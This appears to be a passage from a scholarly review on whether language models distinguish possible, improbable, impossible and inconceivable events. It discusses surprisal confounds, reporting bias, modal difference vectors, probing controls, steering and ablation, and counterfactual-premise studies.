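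That leaves little for a variable for possibility to explain, but the figure is weaker evidence against the structure account than it seems. Sentences from the web mostly describe possible events, so a variable that lowered the probability of impossible endings would rarely affect predictions there. It could matter a great deal in the freezer example and still account for almost none of the overall variation. A correlation also doesn't show how the model arrives at its predictions. In coherent writing, sensible continuations tend to resemble their context in meaning, so even a model that understood kitchens perfectly would make predictions that correlate with similarity. Michaelov and colleagues themselves note that nobody has direct evidence that similarity plays a causal role.

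### The order of learning

Hu and colleagues also tested OLMo, an open model whose developers released copies saved during training, and found that the distinctions between modal categories emerged in a certain order. This order alone does not show that the model builds up an understanding of possibility, as a child might, because models that learn only statistics also learn in stages. In the study of natural sentences, every model's predictions came to resemble the frequencies of single words first, then those of two-word sequences, then those of longer ones. As each new resemblance grew, the older ones weakened.

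A distinction that depends on single words should appear early in training, and one that depends on longer sequences should appear later, whether or not the model represents possibility. The order would support the structure account only if it differed from the one that word and sequence frequencies predict. Researchers could check this by measuring how much of the separation between categories remains in each saved copy of OLMo after adjusting for n-gram probability and similarity.

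### What writers leave out

Writers tend to leave out the obvious, and this reporting bias weakens our assumption so far that text is at least a rough guide to what happens. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured it in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. Writers said that people "were late" about fifteen times as often as they said that people "were on time". They mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although in the United States in 2006 motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often per mile travelled.

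A system that extracted general claims from text had the same problem. It extracted the claim that a person may have eyes almost a million times, but the claim that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times. It also extracted 126 instances of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth, compared with 327 of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun.

The omissions that matter most here are the ones that nobody corrects. Gordon and Van Durme list facts that writers hardly ever state because readers learned them before they could read, such as that an object can't be in two places at once and that people can't walk through walls. These laws separate the impossible from the improbable. Writers often mention exceptions to them, as when someone in a ghost story walks through a wall, because the exceptions are worth reporting.

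Text still conveys some of this information indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that glasses usually break when dropped. Counting assertions misses these clues, but they can help a model predict the words after "but". Reporting bias is therefore more of a problem for simple counting than for learning from text in general.

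The evidence on whether language models overcome reporting bias is mixed, and much of it concerns color. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) collected people's judgments of the colors of 521 common objects. The models' color associations matched the skewed distribution in text more closely than they matched these judgments. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) queried much larger models, including GPT-3 and PaLM, about the typical colors of objects. They concluded that very large models can overcome some biases that come from words occurring near each other. Adding pictures doesn't remove the problem, since people write the captions. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that captions tend to omit counts as well as spatial and temporal information. Spatial and temporal information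 is much of what one needs to judge whether an event is physically possible.

Reporting bias should mainly blur the line between probable and improbable events, because writers skip probable events and dwell on improbable ones. It has less effect on the line between impossible and inconceivable events, because writers have little reason to describe either. The models' success at telling impossible endings from inconceivable ones therefore doesn't show that they have overcome reporting bias.

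### When surprisal is mostly word frequency

Surprisal can also mislead because it can track the frequency of single words very closely, even though researchers use it to measure how well a word fits its context. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, show this using 15,155 metaphorical words in their sentences, each with a human rating of how novel the metaphor is. Earlier work had found that words with higher surprisal tend to be more novel metaphors, which suggested that models and people respond to the same unexpected combinations.

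Momen and Zarrieß found that plain word frequency predicts the novelty ratings better than surprisal does. Frequency estimated from general English usage had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the ratings, where 1 would mean that both put the words in exactly the same order. For surprisal from fully trained Pythia models, the correlation was 0.45 for the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, and fell to 0.31 for the largest, with 12 billion.

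They also followed the smallest model through training. In the table, a word counts as rarer if it has appeared less often in the model's training text so far.

| Training step | Tokens seen | Surprisal and novelty | Rarity and novelty | Surprisal and rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 64 | 134 million | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 128 | 268 million | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
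| 1,000 | 2 billion | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Surprisal predicts novelty best at step 128, after less than a thousandth of the training. At that point its correlation with rarity is 0.95, so the model has learned how common words are and not much else. As the model learns to use context, its surprisal becomes less correlated with rarity and predicts novelty less well. A table of word counts would predict novelty at least as well as the surprisal at step 128, so the third column alone doesn't show that a briefly trained model has a humanlike sense of metaphor.

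The first row has a correlation of 0.22 even though the model has barely begun to train. This is probably an effect of word length. An untrained model assigns every token about the same surprisal, and Momen and Zarrieß add up the surprisals of a word's tokens, so words with several tokens, which are often rare, get higher totals.

Novel metaphors aren't impossible events, so these results don't transfer directly. If "tomorrow" is a more common word than "fire", word frequency can't explain why models give it higher surprisal as a way to chill a drink. Frequency is a more plausible explanation where the less likely event also has the rarer word, as with "oven" and "airfryer". Surprisal and rarity still have a correlation of 0.44 in the largest Pythia model, so using a bigger model reduces this confound but doesn't remove it.

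### What matching can control

Choosing equally common endings controls for the frequency of single words, but not of the phrases that contain them. "Freezer" and "sigh" could have identical counts while "inside a freezer" remained far more common than "inside a sigh". Another option is to adjust for frequency statistically. In the regression on brakes and explorers, relatedness still mattered after this adjustment. But if the measure of frequency is incomplete, the influence it misses can be mistaken for an effect of something else.

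A better design uses every ending in more than one role. Take "freezer" and "oven", and put each after both "baking a cake inside" and "freezing a cake inside". Suppose, as a simplification, that the surprisal of an ending c after a prefix p is a sum of separate contributions:

S(c | p) = F(c) + G(p) + R(c, p) + M(c, p)

F depends only on how rare the ending is, and G only on the prefix. R depends on how well the two go together in text, and M on whether the event is possible. We can then compare the two differences:

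[S(freezer | baking) − S(oven | baking)] − [S(freezer | freezing) − S(oven | freezing)]

F(freezer) and F(oven) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The G terms also cancel. Any remaining difference must come from R or M.

Hu and colleagues considered holding the ending constant in this way for the 2024 version, but found it infeasible for their materials because a word like "superpowers" never makes an event physically possible. Abstract nouns raise a similar difficulty, since nobody can literally do an everyday task inside a sigh. The design works for ovens and freezers, but it can't easily test the distinction between impossible and inconceivable events, which simple counting explains least well.

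Even where the design works, it does not fully separate R from M. Ovens appear with baking in text because people use them to bake. An impossible ending just as strongly associated with baking would be something like a photograph of an oven or a recipe book, and the pairs would then differ in other ways. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* defends the use of minimal pairs to test grammar. Those pairs avoid this difficulty by keeping the message the same, but a test of possibility has to change the message. Researchers who control the training text can remove an association and check whether the model still makes the same judgment, but changing the test sentences cannot remove an association the model has already learned.

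## Do models represent possibility separately from probability?

Changing the test sentences can separate some of the influences on a string probability, but each probability is still a single number that combines them. A model's hidden states contain thousands of numbers, and some combination of these might track whether an event is possible even when the string probability doesn't. Lepori and colleagues looked for such combinations in eleven language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

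### Building a modal difference vector

The method starts with pairs of sentences that differ only in their ending and their modal category. One pair might be "Someone baked a cake inside an airfryer." and "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer." Lepori and colleagues took their pairs from the sentence sets that Hu and colleagues wrote. They gave each sentence to the model separately and recorded the hidden state at the final full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence and the token is the same in every case.

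For pair i, let hᵢ⁺ be the hidden state for the improbable sentence and hᵢ⁻ the one for the impossible sentence, both from the same layer. The modal difference vector is the average difference over all n pairs:

v = (1/n) × [(h₁⁺ − h₁⁻) + … + (hₙ⁺ − hₙ⁻)]

To illustrate this with made-up numbers, suppose that hidden states have only two coordinates and that there are two pairs.

| Pair | Improbable | Impossible | Difference |
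|---|---|---|---|
| Baking a cake in an airfryer or a freezer | (3, 6) | (1, 5) | (2, 1) |
| Chilling a drink with snow or fire | (5, 2) | (1, 3) | (4, −1) |

The average difference is (3, 0). To classify a new pair, we take the dot product of each hidden state with this vector. If the hidden state for cleaning a road is (2.5, 9) and the one for cleaning a cloud is (1.5, 9.5), the scores are 7.5 and 4.5, so the method picks cleaning a road as the possible event. The second coordinate varies a lot from topic to topic, but it doesn't affect the scores because its differences average to zero.

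Averaging the differences gives the same vector as subtracting one category's average from the other's. The pairing still matters because it ensures that both averages cover the same topics. If all the improbable sentences were about kitchens and all the impossible ones were about gardens, the vector would mostly separate kitchens from gardens.

The categories may be easier to separate in some layers of a model than in others, so Lepori and colleagues chose a layer by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the pairs into five parts, computed the vector from four of them, and measured how many pairs in the remaining part it classified correctly. They repeated this until each part had been the test, then kept the layer with the best average, or the median layer in a tie. Finally, they recomputed the vector at that layer from all the pairs. Four categories can be paired in six ways, so each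 model has six vectors, which may come from different layers.

The method only compares two sentences with each other. It doesn't need a cut-off above which an event counts as possible, so high accuracy doesn't show that the model has one.

### Transfer to other sentences

A vector might work on Hu and colleagues' sentences only because of some quirk in how they were written, so Lepori and colleagues tested the vectors on sentences from three other studies. All four sets include probable events but differ in their other categories.

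| Sentences from | Improbable | Impossible | Inconceivable | What rules the event out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues (source of the vectors) | yes | yes | yes | physical laws, or an abstract noun in place of a concrete one |
| Goulding and colleagues, 2024 | yes | yes | no | various laws, including biological ones, as in "born with 2 wings" |
| Vega-Mendoza and colleagues | yes | no | yes | an inanimate thing in an animate role |
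| Kauf and colleagues | yes | no | yes | an inanimate thing in an animate role |

They compared the vectors with three other ways of classifying the same pairs: string probability, a random direction in the hidden-state space, and a principal component (a direction along which the hidden states for Wikipedia text vary most). They considered the first three components at each layer and used cross-validation to pick the one that best separated Hu and colleagues' pairs.

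In the five models with at least two billion parameters, the modal difference vectors matched or outperformed string probability for every pair of categories available in the outside sentences, sometimes by a wide margin. Brown University's news release about the study, *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), reports roughly 85% accuracy in distinguishing improbable events from impossible ones.

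The most informative pairs are those in which the inconceivable sentence ends with a word more related to its context than the improbable sentence does. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is inconceivable but on topic, while the version ending in "traveler" is merely improbable. String probability systematically misclassified such pairs, as Michaelov and colleagues had found with the same materials, but the modal difference vectors classified them reliably. The models' hidden states therefore contain information about the two sentences that string probability does not reveal.

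This result also makes two simple explanations of the vectors less likely. The first is that the hidden state at the full stop records how surprising the preceding words were, so the vector is another measure of surprisal. If so, it should have failed on the microscope, as string probability did. The second is that the vector only tracks whether the nouns are concrete, which could happen because Hu and colleagues made their inconceivable sentences with abstract nouns. But microscopes and travelers are both concrete, and the vector still separates them.

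However, the principal components, which come from ordinary text unrelated to modal categories, also did well on these pairs. A common difference between sentences, perhaps whether they are about people or things, may be enough to separate a traveler from a microscope. The principal components did worse on Kauf and colleagues' pairs about teachers and laptops, where both sentences use the same words in different roles, though string probability did well on them. Only the modal difference vectors classified both kinds of pair reliably, which is better evidence for them than either result alone.

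Both of these tests concern inconceivable events. Only the sentences from Goulding and colleagues test whether the vectors transfer to new impossible events, so the evidence that the vectors represent impossibility in general comes from one outside dataset. The test is reasonable because wings on a newborn violate biology, whereas the source sentences violate physics. But it has no pairs designed so that the impossible event is the more closely related one. None of the outside datasets contains both impossible and inconceivable events, so they can't show whether the distinction between the two transfers.

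### Size and order of learning

The results were worse in the six models with fewer than two billion parameters, where string probability separated probable from inconceivable events better than the vectors did. Lepori and colleagues infer that no single direction in these models covers both abstract nouns (a cake baked inside a sigh) and inanimate agents (a laptop that buys a teacher). A small model may have a separate signal for each.

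Hu and colleagues found that the surprisal gap between categories hardly depends on model size. The contrast suggests that a small model's probabilities can separate the categories in one set of sentences even if the model has no internal direction that works on new kinds of violation. The two-billion-parameter threshold is approximate, because the largest model below it, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest above it, Gemma 2 2B, has about 2.6 billion. Four of the six smaller models also belong to the GPT-2 family, which dates from 2019, so differences in training may explain part of the difference between smaller and larger models.

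On Hu and colleagues' sentences, the distinctions appear in the same order across larger models, later points in training and deeper layers. Models first separate the inconceivable from everything else, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Surprisal follows the same order, and here too the order alone doesn't show that the models are building up an understanding of possibility.

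### Predicting how people sort events

People often disagree about whether an event is possible. Lepori and colleagues tested whether the vectors could predict the share of people who chose each category, including for events that divided them. They scored each sentence along three vectors: probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable. Writing these scores as s₁, s₂ and s₃, they fitted a logistic regression of this form:

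P(category k) = exp(aₖ + bₖ₁s₁ + bₖ₂s₂ + bₖ₃s₃) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all categories

Lepori and colleagues fitted the regression's a and b values to people's answers. To avoid testing the regression on sentences used to fit it, they left out one sentence at a time, fitted the regression to the others and predicted the answers for the missing one. They repeated this with string probability, which gives only one number per sentence.

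The table shows predictions based on Gemma 2 9B for six of Goulding and colleagues' events, next to the share of adults who called each event possible.

| Someone is about to … | People | Three vectors | String probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
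| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

String probability barely distinguishes these events. Its predictions all lie between 0.57 and 0.70, close to 0.60, the average of people's answers for the six events. The vectors separate the events well and put staying awake for five days, which people disagree about, in the middle, though they overestimate how many people think someone could stay awake for five years. These are selected examples, but across the three datasets used for this comparison, the vectors generally matched people's answers better than the other methods did.

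Three numbers can fit the data more easily than one, but that cannot be the only reason for the better fit, because Lepori and colleagues also tried three random directions and three principal components, and both did worse. They then removed the vectors one at a time. For the data with all four categories, removing any of the three significantly worsened the predictions. For the two datasets in which people chose between only two answers, such as possible and impossible, removing one vector made no significant difference.

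This does not show that modal categories need more than one scale. A logistic regression can divide a single scale into several ordered categories, and three imperfect measurements of the same quantity can predict better than one. If three thermometers are all somewhat unreliable, removing any of them would make our estimate worse, even though there is only one temperature. To show that there are several scales, one would need events that match on one score but differ on another, with people's answers reflecting that difference.

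### Two kinds of probability

The comparison with string probability does not rule out that the model has an internal estimate of how likely the event itself is, free of many of the influences that distort string probability. Such an estimate would outperform string probability on all these tests while still placing every event on a single scale of likelihood.

A single scale of event likelihood, with a gradual transition from "possible" to "impossible", would produce the same pattern across the six events in the table. Staying awake for five hours is more likely than staying awake for five days, which is more likely than staying awake for five years, and cleaning a cloud is less likely than cleaning a road. The result shows that the vectors measure something other than sentence probability, but it doesn't show that they measure possibility rather than event likelihood.

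Lepori and colleagues provide some evidence on what the vectors measure by correlating the scores with people's ratings of the same sentences. Some ratings, including how likely each event is, came from Hu and colleagues. Others came from 2,000 short, varied sentences that people had rated for grammar, emotional tone, how easy they are to picture and other properties.

Scores on the probable–improbable vector correlated strongly with the event's rated likelihood and less with anything else. Scores on the impossible–inconceivable vector instead correlated with how easy a sentence is to picture and how much it makes readers think of physical objects or places. The two vectors therefore seem to measure different things, which is evidence for more than one dimension.

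Lepori and colleagues suggest that people may tell inconceivable events from impossible ones by whether they can imagine them. The correlation could have a simpler explanation, though. The inconceivable endings are abstract nouns, which are hard to picture, so a direction that separated them from concrete nouns like "freezer" and "fire" would probably correlate with ease of picturing whether or not imagination plays any role.

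The vector between improbable and impossible events matters most for the question of possibility, but it is the hardest to interpret. Its scores correlate with how likely an event is, how easy it is to picture, and whether the sentence is grammatical and makes sense. The vector could represent possibility, which is related to all of these, or a mixture of them. The evidence against a single scale is therefore strongest for the distinction between two kinds of impossible event, and weakest for the distinction between possible and impossible events.

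### What else a direction could encode

If two groups of sentences differ in several ways, the average difference between their hidden states will reflect all of them. This applies to probes in general, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the input from a model's hidden states. A modal difference vector is one of the simplest kinds of probe.

Logical validity and plausibility are two properties whose representations overlap in some language models. An argument is logically valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the conclusion is absurd. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) compares the direction for validity with the direction for plausibility using their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, the similarity was between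 0.48 and 0.64. For two other concepts it was much closer to zero. A researcher who used such a validity direction to find valid arguments would therefore also select for plausibility to some extent.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, use several controls for this kind of problem. They use the same subtraction of averages to look for a direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models. For each probe, they also build a null probe by shuffling the "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" labels before computing the averages, which shows what accuracy to expect when the labels carry no information. This is a form of control task, in which a probe is trained on labels unrelated to the property of interest. If a probe does nearly as well on the control task as on the real one, its accuracy is weak evidence about what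 the model represents.

Another control uses the words just before the two sentences diverge. In "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump", the hidden states at "dogs" can't contain information about which sentence is ungrammatical. Li and Kim found that the accuracy of probes at such positions differed from that of the null probes by less than three percentage points. They therefore counted a probe as successful only if it was significantly more accurate than the null probe, by at least five points.

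A third control tests the probe on properties that tend to accompany grammaticality. If a direction encodes grammaticality, it should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones across many kinds of error, but not true statements from false ones or plausible events from implausible ones. Li and Kim use Hu and colleagues' sentences for part of this test and conclude that the separation holds across many kinds of error and that related properties can't fully explain it.

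The improbable–impossible vector might represent whether a statement is true rather than whether the event it describes is possible. "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" is both false and impossible, while the same sentence about an airfryer is probably true, so a direction for truth could separate the two. False statements about possible things, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and true statements about impossible things, such as "Nobody can bake a cake inside a freezer", could test this. If the vector measures whether the described event could happen, its score should not depend on whether the statement is true.

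### Contradictions and paradoxes

One might expect a general representation of impossibility to cover things ruled out by logic as well as things ruled out by physics, such as freezers that bake. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) studied how Gemma 3 4B responds to contradictions and paradoxes, which don't fit neatly into the report's modal categories. For example, a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle can't exist under any physical laws, but we understand the description well enough to see why.

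Lee built 85 statements from 17 cases, including the square circle, the sentence "This sentence is false" and a ship whose planks have all been replaced. Each case had one main version, three rewordings and a similar statement without the problem, such as "A square is drawn inside a circle." The model had to label each statement as coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined. An underdetermined statement raises an open conceptual question without contradicting itself.

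The model gave the intended label for 47 of the 85 statements. It labeled 58 statements as paradoxes, including 12 of the 24 direct contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent controls. It seemed better at detecting that a statement was odd than at identifying the problem.

Lee then trained a probe to separate the coherent statements from all the others, using the hidden state just before the model began its answer. Lee kept all five versions of a case together in either the training or the test data, so the probe could not succeed by matching a test statement to a reworded version in the training data. Since 68 of the 85 statements were not coherent, a classifier that always answered "not coherent" would be right 80% of the time. Lee therefore reports balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for the two groups and gives such a classifier 0.50.

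The probe's balanced accuracy rose from 0.50 at the input to a peak of 0.79 at layer 18. A classifier that used only text length reached 0.54, and classifiers that used the words or letter sequences in the statements reached at most 0.52. Lee also compared the probe's result with results from 1,999 shuffles of the labels within each case, and it remained significant after correction for testing 35 depths. The probe therefore used information that these simple text features did not provide.

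Lee acknowledges a weakness in the design. Every coherent statement was written as a control and every other statement as a target or a rewording of one, so the two groups may differ in ways that word counts don't capture. The study also covers only one model and 17 independent cases. Lee declines to conclude that the model represents impossibility, partly because a liar sentence, a square circle and the rebuilt ship fail in different ways. In Lee's view, whether the structure counts as a concept depends on whether it carries over to new systems of rules, holds up in other models and helps produce the answer.

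### Does the model use the direction?

Even a probe that measures exactly the right property only shows that the information is available. In the earlier example with two coordinates, the vector was (3, 0). If the later layers used only the second coordinate, the vector would still classify sentences correctly, but the first coordinate would not affect the model's output. To find out whether a direction affects the output, researchers have to change the hidden states and observe what happens.

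Lepori and colleagues tried steering Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B by adding a multiple of the vector to the hidden states while each model generated text. They used thirty sentence beginnings and generated five continuations for each, both with and without steering toward improbable, impossible or inconceivable events. Some of the results look right. After "Someone fixed the car with a", Gemma's unsteered continuations included "screwdriver". Steering toward the improbable produced "rubber band", and steering toward the inconceivable produced "smile".

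Other continuations fit their intended category less well. When steered toward the inconceivable, Llama wrote about hitting a ball with a hammer, a bat or a club, all of which are possible. When steered toward the impossible, it wrote about treating a wound using a "Japanese" or a "French", which looks more like damaged grammar than a violation of physical law.

To measure how well steering worked across all thirty beginnings, Lepori and colleagues computed how surprising the steered text was to the same model without steering. Surprisal was generally lowest for unsteered text and rose as they steered toward improbable, then impossible, then inconceivable events. They regard this as the desired effect because surprisal increases in the same order in Hu and colleagues' sentences.

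But the vectors are supposed to represent something other than surprisal, and steering that only made the model produce less likely text would also pass this test. Almost any large change to the hidden states might do that, and Lepori and colleagues compared the steered text with unsteered text, not with text steered by a random vector of the same length. The order of the three conditions is somewhat harder to explain this way. It could arise, however, if the vector between probable and inconceivable sentences is longer than the one between probable and improbable sentences, since the researchers multiplied both by the same number. Asking people to sort the steered sentences into categories would be a more direct test. The experiment does show that adding the vectors changes what the models write. Lepori and colleagues also present it as preliminary evidence that the vectors can steer a model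 toward the intended category, but only examples like those above and the surprisal results support that.

Steering shows what happens when a signal is made stronger than usual. Ablation removes the signal instead. If u is the modal difference vector scaled to have length 1, one can remove it from a hidden state h as follows:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

In the example, u is (1, 0), so the hidden state for cleaning a road changes from (2.5, 9) to (0, 9). If the model then stopped distinguishing possible from impossible events but otherwise worked as before, this would be good evidence that it had relied on the direction. If nothing changed, the direction might be unused, or the model might store the same information elsewhere. If the model got worse at everything, the ablation may have damaged it in general. Researchers therefore compare the result with the effect of removing random directions and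 test abilities that should be unaffected.

Lepori and colleagues removed vectors one at a time from the regression that predicts people's answers. This shows which scores help predict those answers, but not what the language model would do without the corresponding directions.

A signal that can be read from a model's hidden states can have little effect on its behavior. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) studies questions that have no valid answer because of how they are set up, which is a different sense of "impossible" from a violation of physical law. It identifies a direction in the hidden states that reflects recognition of such questions. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the one associated with refusing unsafe requests (alignment 0.087) and had an alignment of 0.40 with a direction based on whether the model's answer showed awareness of the problem. The models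 rarely used standard refusal language for these questions, even when their hidden states showed that they had recognized the problem. A model might likewise represent correctly what is possible and still give an answer that ignores it.

### Which parts of a model produce human-like answers?

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, ran the kind of ablation missing for the modal difference vectors, though on a different task. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with a missing word and two options. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The correct answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove. Others are about moving objects or directions, such as whether Chicago is still north of Ali after he turns around.

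People were right 71% of the time on average, and their mistakes depended on details that should be irrelevant. In a follow-up set, 79% recognized that coffee on the table would get colder when Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% recognized this for stew. People tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same question again, so inattention can't fully explain the errors. The models made similar mistakes. Gemma 4 12B matched people best, with a correlation of 0.89 between its results and theirs across scenario types.

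Such errors suggest that people and models match familiar patterns instead of applying a general rule. But a model could represent the rule correctly and still apply it inconsistently. Studdiford and Lupyan therefore examined the models' attention heads, which carry information between token positions. They sometimes call these heads "neurons".

They sorted the heads using two kinds of change to a scenario. Changing "The painting is North of Ali" to "The painting is South of Ali" alters the relation and therefore the correct answer. Changing the painting to a mountain alters only the content, and the correct answer stays the same. For each head, they estimated what would happen if its output for the original scenario were replaced with its output for the changed one. This technique is known as patching. The measure is the model's preference for the correct option:

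D = score of the correct option − score of the incorrect option

If D is 2 for the original scenario and 0.5 after the replacement, the head's effect is 1.5. Averaging these effects over many scenarios gives each head one score for changes of relation and another for changes of content. The models contain both structure-sensitive heads, whose relation score is much higher than their content score, and content-sensitive heads, for which the reverse is true.

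Activity in the content-sensitive heads predicted people's accuracy better than activity in the structure-sensitive heads did. To test their causal role, Studdiford and Lupyan set the output of the most content-sensitive heads to zero, a few at first and then more. The match between the model and people quickly got worse. Removing the same number of structure-sensitive heads had less effect than removing random heads. The pattern held in Gemma 4 12B and across the fifteen models for which they ran the analysis. It also held in the follow-up set, where only the object varied within each scenario, as with the coffee and the stew.

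They conclude that the models respond like people because they match patterns. The ablation supports this more strongly than a correlation could, since it shows that human-like answers depend on the content-sensitive heads. But these heads tend to be in earlier layers than the structure-sensitive ones. Later layers depend on earlier ones, so removing early heads may do more damage regardless of what those heads do. Random heads from the same layers would be a better control than random heads from the whole model. The method also selects heads by the difference between their two scores, so a head that scores high on both may end up in neither group.

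DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 answered 90% and 87% of the questions correctly, well above the human average, but their answers resembled people's less closely because they avoided common mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan could not inspect these models' mechanisms and draw no firm conclusion about them. In the models they could inspect, removing content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more than removing structure-sensitive or random ones. The statistical evidence for this was much weaker than for the match with people, but it suggests that content-sensitive heads contribute to correct answers as well as errors.

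The study doesn't test possibility directly, because participants chose the more likely of two outcomes and the less likely one was often possible too. Someone who says that the stew gets warmer is wrong about what will probably happen, but may still know that stew on a table can cool. The results also don't rule out an internal variable for possibility, and Studdiford and Lupyan explicitly allow that both people and machines may have genuine world models.

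According to Brown University, Lepori stresses that where people were evenly split between "impossible" and "improbable", the models' internal scores were close to evenly split too. The scores predict human judgment impressively well. But they are less convincing evidence that models represent possibility separately from probability if people's judgments of everyday events depend heavily on familiar content, because a model could reproduce people's uncertainty by relying on the same associations. For example, cleaning a floor with a hat, which divides people, may seem borderline because hats are somewhat like cloths. A model could reach the same verdict from that resemblance without working out whether the hat would clean anything.

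## Can models reason from premises that contradict what they learned?

In the example of cleaning a floor with a hat, we could add that all hats are made of solid glass. A hat would then be useless for mopping, although what the model learned about hats and cloths would not have changed. The added sentence is a counterfactual premise, an assumption that contradicts the facts but that the model must reason from.

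For most questions the frequent answer is also correct, so a correct answer is weak evidence of how the model found it. A counterfactual premise makes the frequent and correct answers differ. Under the frequency account, the model would keep giving the familiar answer. Under the association account, its answer would shift toward whatever the words of the premise suggest, and under the structure account, it would follow what the premise implies.

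These last two predictions are often the same. After "Suppose that fire is cold", a model might answer that fire would chill a drink either by working out the consequences or by associating "cold" with "chill". A better test uses a premise whose meaning requires a different answer from the one its words suggest. It also includes a matching question without the premise, because the task itself may be too hard for a model that fails both versions.

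Some premises have no agreed consequences. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, give the example "Suppose 6 is a prime number" and ask whether 6 is then divisible by 2. If we keep the rule that 2 is the only even prime, the answer is no. If we keep the fact that 6 is 2 times 3, the answer is yes. Whoever writes the premise has to leave enough of the world intact for an answer to follow. (The word "counterfactual" here covers any false assumption, whereas Judea Pearl's formal definition requires a causal model.)

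### Cue words

An early study shows that a model's response to a cue word can easily be mistaken for reasoning. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) gave five models passages such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with", and compared the probabilities of "cabbages" and "fish" as the next word. In a large set of generated items, GPT-3 gave "cabbages" a higher probability than "fish" 71.3% of the time after this premise, but only 2.5% of the time when the passage began "Because cats are carnivores". The other four models, including GPT-2 and BERT, also shifted toward "cabbages", though less strongly.

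The models might have shifted toward "cabbages" only because "vegetarians" appeared nearby. Li and colleagues therefore kept the premise and changed the second sentence to "In reality, families feed cats with", which makes "fish" the correct ending but leaves the cue word in place. GPT-3's preference for "cabbages" fell from 71.3% to 28.0%. The other models' preferences changed by less than nine percentage points, and BERT's rose, so most of the models were following the cue word.

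GPT-3 did better, but not consistently. On a small set of hand-written items, its preference fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%. In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the cats with "pets" so that knowledge about cats could not help. After "If the pets were vegetarians", a reader should infer that the pets are not vegetarians and expect people to feed them fish. GPT-3 chose "fish" in 47.6% of these items, compared with 32.2% when the passage stated that the pets are vegetarians. The words "if" and "were" affected its predictions, but the cue word usually had more influence.

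Li and colleagues found that stronger knowledge of the facts went with a stronger response to a false premise. The more strongly a model preferred "fish" without any context, the more it tended to prefer "cabbages" after the premise that cats are vegetarian. They suggest facts that come up often in training may also come up often in hypothetical discussions. If so, a model could have learned how people talk about vegetarian cats without learning to reason from premises in general.

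*Reasoning or Reciting?* by Wu and colleagues (2024) altered the rules of tasks instead of facts about the world. Lin and colleagues cite it for the idea that training covers only a small, factual part of the questions one could ask. This is too strong, since novels and online discussions are full of false premises. But it explains why good results on ordinary questions are weak evidence that a model can answer altered ones.

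### Changed rules and changed names

When a model fails on an altered task, the cause may be the new rule or the difficulty of the task itself. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) kept the difficulty nearly constant by using a soccer shootout. Two teams take five shots each, a short commentary records which shots hit the net, and the model names the winner. One altered rule gives a team a score when it misses, and another makes the team with the lowest score the winner. Under either rule, the model only has to count up to five shots for each team and compare the totals.

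Other versions replace points with ice creams or have the teams shoot a net into a ball. These sound stranger, but ordinary counting still gives the right winner, so the frequent answer is also the correct one. The scoring changes make the two answers differ whenever one team has more hits, so a model that ignored the changes would name the wrong team. It would be right only about ties, which have a probability of 252/1024, or about 25%, if each shot has an even chance of hitting.

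Albright and colleagues tested 14 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, with 100 commentaries per version. Average accuracy was 96.4% under ordinary rules, 95.2% when the lowest score won and 90.7% when misses scored. Accuracy varied widely between models. Gemma 2 27B fell from 81% to 48% when misses scored. GPT-4.1 mini got every game right when misses scored, but only 78% when the lowest score won. DeepSeek-R1 and a Nemotron model, the two that Albright and colleagues classify as reasoning models, made no mistakes under any of the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they classify as a non-reasoning model, also made no mistakes.

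Most of these models usually followed the stated rule, and none scored as low as 25%. The cause of the remaining errors is less clear. Albright and colleagues found that models were less certain of their wrong answers than of their right ones, but they acknowledge that this doesn't establish a bias toward real soccer, because a model can also be wrong by chance. A more direct check would count how often the wrong answer names the team that would have won under ordinary rules.

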